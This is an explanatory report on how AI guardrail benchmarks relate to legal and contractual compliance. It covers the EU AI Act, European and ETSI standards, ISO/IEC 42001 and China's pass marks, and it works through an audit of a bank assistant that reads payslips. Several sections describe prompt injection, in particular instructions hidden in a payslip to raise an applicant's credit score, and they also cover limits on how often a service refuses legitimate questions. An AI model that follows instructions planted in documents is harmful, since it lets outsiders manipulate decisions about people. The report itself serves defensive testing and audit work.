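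Optional parts make a standard easier to adopt, but they also make claims of support harder to interpret. Fogel explains that a simple product can implement only a small core of OWASP's ACS and leave out extras such as a live inventory of an agent's components. Two products that "support ACS" may therefore share little more than that core.

The safest things to standardise now are the facts about each event: the input, the output text, the product's own verdict, its version and settings, the time and the user. People can map these facts to new categories later. If a product redacts text but its log records only "allow", nobody can recover the redaction from that log. Shared verdicts and risk categories can wait until several independently written products have successfully exchanged real events.

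Even without a common standard, the bank's contract can require the vendor to export these facts in a documented format, name the version of any standard it supports, and pass the payslip test with the bank's own monitoring system. If a common standard emerges later, the bank can convert its old records instead of starting again.

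## What a benchmark can prove for compliance

A bank would show someone checking whether it has met a requirement the same records that let it recalculate a guardrail's score. How much a benchmark result helps depends on who set the requirement and how precisely they wrote it.

### Laws, standards, certificates and contracts

A vendor that calls its product "compliant" could be referring to any of five things.

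| Source of the requirement | Example | What meeting it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | The company may sell or use the system |
| Harmonised standard | EN 18286, on quality management | Regulators presume that the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers |
| Voluntary standard | ETSI EN 304 223, on AI security | No automatic legal benefit |
| Certification | A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside assessor confirms that an organisation follows a standard |
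| Contract | The bank's payslip test | The vendor has delivered what it promised |

A voluntary standard can become mandatory if a law or contract adopts it. For example, since March 2026, makers of internet-connected consumer devices sold in Australia have had to meet security rules based on an earlier standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026).

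The word "standard" can also refer to a draft test that no law requires, such as version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor that claims to be compliant which document and version it means, and who checked its compliance.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) includes AI used for credit scoring in this category and puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The bank's assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only answered questions and looked up accounts. It could become high-risk if the bank also used it to read payslips and judge who can afford a loan.

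The duty applies to the whole AI system, so a guardrail alone can't make the bank compliant. If the bank builds the assistant, or has it built and runs it under its own name, the bank is the "provider" and must show that the system meets the requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

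Prompt injection isn't on that list by name, but it fits the general duty, since an injection in a payslip is an attempt to alter the system's output. Lawyers might still argue about whether the duty covers a customer who plants an injection in his own payslip, because the bank has authorised him to use the assistant but not to change how it judges loans.

Article 15 sets no detection rate or attack success rate. It mentions benchmarks in a sentence that requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That sentence doesn't require companies to run a benchmark, and it doesn't mention cybersecurity.

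The omission may not matter much. The Act separates robustness, which concerns errors and faults, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both as resilience against disruptions to performance. Under that interpretation, an attack success rate could reasonably count as a relevant performance metric.

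Providers also have to put some test results in a system's instructions for use. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of cybersecurity against which they tested the system, but it doesn't prescribe a metric. One provider could report the share of 50 old jailbreaks that its system blocked, and another the success rate of an adaptive attacker after 100 attempts, and the two figures would not be comparable.

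Checklists can make the duty look easier than it is. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article into actions that a company can mark yes or no. One action is to complete and record tests of the system under difficult conditions. A "yes" shows that the tests took place, but a guardrail that missed most of the attacks would earn the same "yes" as one that stopped them all.

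### The European standard that is still missing

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such general duties into technical requirements. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

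Only that listing creates a "presumption of conformity". A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why. A provider can instead comply in its own way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements. The Commission's review matters because, as Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, standards bodies could in theory adopt a blank or plainly wrong text.

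Only EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company that provides credit-scoring software can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its defences against attack.

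The cybersecurity standard is a draft, prEN 18282. The draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), states that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. The public could comment in Germany until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

Providers won't get the presumption as soon as the cybersecurity standard is published. EN 18286 took effect about two and a half months after CEN and CENELEC announced it. At that pace, the presumption from the cybersecurity standard would start around the end of March 2027. It could easily take longer, since CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the AI standards in April and August 2025.

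The draft's contents cover much of what a good benchmark needs, including tests for poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks, what the attacker knows, and which events should trigger testing. A separate clause on threats to generative models is useful because the draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which poorly fits attacks such as placing a paragraph of instructions in a payslip.

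The draft is supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with two kinds of testing and the start of the documentation chapter. That leaves little room for a pass mark for each kind of attack, so providers will probably have to set and justify most pass marks themselves. If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", they may also use another measure instead, as long as they explain why in the technical documentation.

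*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response at the comment stage. The comments are then left for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes that route, a gap that reviewers have already spotted in its testing rules could remain in the first edition, which gives providers a presumption of conformity.

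The late standards have also delayed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites them among the reasons that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, from 2 August 2028. If the cybersecurity standard arrived by the end of March 2027, a credit-scoring provider would have about eight months to test against it.

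### ETSI's security baseline

ETSI already has a finished standard for AI security. EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. But the British government plans to align its own code of practice with it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

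The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It defines a "developer" as whoever creates or adapts an AI system and a "system operator" as whoever runs it, so a bank that builds and runs its own assistant is both.

| Subject | What the company has to do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Required |
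| Release | Developers test every system before release | Required |
| Deployment | Operators test the system before they deploy it | Required |
| Models from elsewhere | Rerun evaluations on released models before using them | Required |
| New settings | Review the security risks they create | Required |
| Independent testers | Use outside testers with relevant skills | Recommended |
| Major updates | Run a new round of security tests | Recommended |
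| System prompts | Keep a log of changes that affect how the system works | Recommended |

These rules are good testing practice. They require the bank to rerun evaluations on a model it did not build, rather than just file the vendor's score, and to test the assistant before customers use it. But the rules for keeping a score up to date are weaker. A company could replace its model, review the risks, decide against new tests and still meet every requirement about updates.

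None of the 13 principles sets a pass mark. One assessor might decide that a system "withstands" attacks if it resists 60% of injections, while another might require 99%. As of January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformance with the standard, according to techUK.

ETSI has written a testing specification before, for connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes the German security agency as saying that it makes results comparable. But the device standard targets elementary faults such as easily guessed passwords. Two testers checking whether every camera leaves the factory with the same password should get the same answer. Testers who try to hijack an AI assistant may get different results unless TS 104 216 also specifies the attacks,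 the number of attempts and the definition of success.

In another specification, TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and offers a method for automated, continuous assessment. This would quickly reveal an update that broke a defence, but would miss a new kind of attack unless somebody added that attack to the automated tests.

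### Management systems and lists of controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It covers how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, and chooses and reviews controls. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

MLCommons describes how its jailbreak benchmark could support such a system. The bank would run the test and enter the "resilience gap", the drop in safe responses under attack, in the risk assessment that clause 6.1 of the standard requires. If the gap was too large, the bank might add an input filter. It would record that decision in its Statement of Applicability, which lists an organisation's chosen controls and the reasons for them. It would then rerun the test to see whether the filter had helped. The datasets, settings, logs and judge version would remain available to an auditor.

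That is a sensible use of a benchmark, because an auditor can trace a decision back to a measurement. But the resilience gap is a poor target. Suppose one model gives safe responses 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack, while another gives them 70% and 60% of the time. The second model has half the gap, but under attack it gives unsafe responses 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the first. The bank should set its target for the score under attack. It should also allow for mistakes by the benchmark's judge, which could account for much of the drop that MLCommons measured.

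A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence of how an organisation manages AI. The bank could hold one even if its guardrail missed a third of all injections, as long as the bank had measured the problem, recorded it and followed its own procedure for accepting the risk. A vendor's certificate likewise doesn't show how well its guardrail detects attacks.

The US standards institute NIST starts instead from controls, such as limiting access and keeping logs. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists hundreds of them for security and privacy, and an "overlay" adapts a selection to a particular situation. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay could include a control that restricts the permissions of the bank's assistant, and an end-to-end test could then show whether the restriction holds when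 a payslip contains an injection.

### Pass marks in China's standard

China has gone further towards numerical pass marks. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended instead of mandatory. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which set these thresholds for a service's answers:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
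|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the service should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

These tests cover content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A service could pass them all and still follow an instruction hidden in a document, so they are not a benchmark for guardrails against prompt injection.

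The form of the rule is still instructive because it limits refusals of legitimate questions as well as answers to forbidden ones, which FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards does not. A fixed number also makes it hard to dispute whether a service has passed.

The samples are small for such precise thresholds, though. A service that really refuses 93% of forbidden questions has about a 10% chance of refusing at least 95% in a sample of 300. If the company could test it five times with new samples and report only the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 40%. A rule with a pass mark therefore needs to limit retests or require companies to report all of them.

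The other weakness of a threshold is that it doesn't specify how hard the questions are, so a company that writes its own can make 95% easy to reach. Process duties like those in ETSI's standard avoid false precision and can adapt to new attacks, but a company can perform them badly. A regulator could combine thresholds with process duties by fixing the attacks, the sample size and the limits on both kinds of error, and updating the attacks on a published schedule.

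### High compliance scores and weak defences

SecureIQLab's test of 12 conventional cloud firewalls shows that products can score much higher for compliance than for resistance to attack. The firewalls averaged 94.3% for compliance but only 48.7% against advanced techniques for evading detection, such as encrypted attacks and malicious code that keeps changing its form.

Those two averages are the same in both of SecureIQLab's accounts of the test, but other figures are not.

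| Figure | Press release, March 2026 | Report page |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, average | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Defence against advanced evasion, average | 48.73% | 48.73% |
| Operational efficiency, average | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Security efficacy, average | 66.7% | 64.55% |
| Gap between best and worst on efficacy | 62 points | 54 points |

SecureIQLab's *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* also states that only 11 of the 12 products completed full testing, but SecureIQLab (2026) announced scores for 12. Leaving out one product can't explain the new figures. Without the highest scorer, the average would fall to 63.8%, and without the lowest it would rise to 69.5%. Leaving out any other product would not change the gap between best and worst. SecureIQLab must therefore have changed some scores or how it combined them, and neither account explains the change. A buyer who quotes the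 efficacy figures should give the source and date.

The 94.3% and 48.7% scores come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that compliance makes firewalls weaker. The compliance test measured whether products could meet regulatory and policy requirements. A buyer would need both scores for each product to find out whether more compliant products also resist evasion better. Even then, the compliance scores probably wouldn't help much. Four vendors scored 100% and the rest averaged about 91%, so most products must have had similar scores.

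The test didn't cover guardrails, but reports on them should also give the two scores separately. If a report on AI firewalls averaged a compliance score of 94.3% with a score of 48.7% for stopping attacks, the result would be 71.5%, which might look acceptable to a bank mainly worried about attacks.

### One requirement, from the law to the auditor

Suppose the bank uses its assistant for loan applications. The assistant reads each applicant's payslips, and a credit model scores the application. The system would then be high-risk, and from December 2027 the bank would have to show that outsiders can't manipulate it. The evidence might look like this.

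| Link | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Outsiders can't alter the system's output by exploiting its vulnerabilities (Article 15) |
| The bank's own version | Instructions hidden in a payslip don't improve an applicant's credit score |
| Control | A guardrail checks each payslip, and the credit model receives only the pay and dates taken from it |
| Test | Score 300 applications twice, with and without an injection in the payslip |
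| Threshold | No score improves, and the guardrail blocks at most 1% of 1,000 genuine payslips |
| Tested version | Guardrail, language model, instructions, credit model and all settings |
| Date | 1 September 2027, with a repeat after every change |
| Auditor | Checks the log, compares the tested version with the live one and reruns some of the attacks |

The bank's version of the requirement is narrower than the law. For example, it leaves out attacks that expose other applicants' data, which need a separate test, and applicants who simply lie about their pay, whom the bank has to catch by checking with employers or tax records.

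Running each application twice, once with the injection and once without, shows whether the injection changed the result. If the language model sometimes reads the same payslip differently, the bank should also run some clean payslips twice. Otherwise it might not be able to tell a successful attack from ordinary variation.

If none of the 300 scores improves, the bank can be 95% confident that such injections succeed less than 1% of the time. That doesn't show whether the protection is "appropriate". If 20 applicants a month tried an injection, a 1% success rate would mean about 2.4 wrongly improved scores a year. If each led to a loan that was never repaid, the bank would lose about £1,200 a year with a limit of £500 per loan and £120,000 with a limit of £50,000. The same test result could therefore justify the product with the £500 limit but not the one with the £50,000 limit.

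The bank therefore needs a written argument that connects the measured rate to the harm that could result. It could lower the limit for loans that the assistant handles alone, or have staff check the largest ones. Either change might reduce the risk more cheaply than a better guardrail.

The AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside auditor. The bank may still want an independent check, since the people who built the system have an interest in a good result. ETSI's standard also recommends independent testers.

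### Where the chain breaks

The most common weak point is probably the version tested. The draft European standard defines a system's configuration as its parameters, system prompts, execution settings and connections to other software. Changing any of these can make the system behave differently from the one in the test report. Changing the threshold alone can make a detector miss most of the attacks it used to catch, as happened with PIGuard in Liu's comparison. If the bank tested its guardrail at a sensitive setting and relaxed the setting after customers complained, the September result would no longer apply to the guardrail in use.

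An auditor can check some of this with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, which change whenever the file changes. ETSI's standard requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share. If the hash in the test log matches the one for the live model, the bank is using the model it tested. Hashes help less when a guardrail runs on its vendor's servers, because the bank can't inspect the files and has to trust the vendor.

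An auditor can check more directly by rerunning some of the attacks against a copy of the live system. The table shows how likely the auditor is to see at least one attack succeed, assuming the attacks are independent.

| Attacks rerun | If 1% now succeed | If 5% now succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Thirty attacks would usually reveal a badly misconfigured guardrail but not a slight decline in performance. The auditor should choose them at random after the bank has locked the configuration, so that nobody can prepare the system for those particular attacks.

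Evidence can also fail because the test measured something other than the requirement. Even a perfect score on MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, filed under Article 15, would leave the bank's requirement untested, because the benchmark has no injections hidden in documents.

A threshold can lose its meaning if someone chooses it after seeing the results. If two of the 300 scores improved and the bank then decided 1% was acceptable, the report would still show a pass. The auditor can prevent this by asking for a dated copy of the test plan. If the bank has a good reason to change the threshold, it should record the change and run a new test with different attacks.

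The result also becomes weaker evidence over time, even if the system doesn't change. The 300 injections are a static test, so the bank should add an adaptive one, record how many attempts the attacker had, and repeat it with a stronger attacking model when one becomes available. A year later, an auditor should not accept the original 300 attacks alone as proof that the system resists current ones.

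Finally, a system can pass every AI test and still be insecure. The draft European standard covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An attacker who steals an employee's password could change the credit scores in the bank's database without using prompt injection, and no guardrail benchmark would detect the problem.
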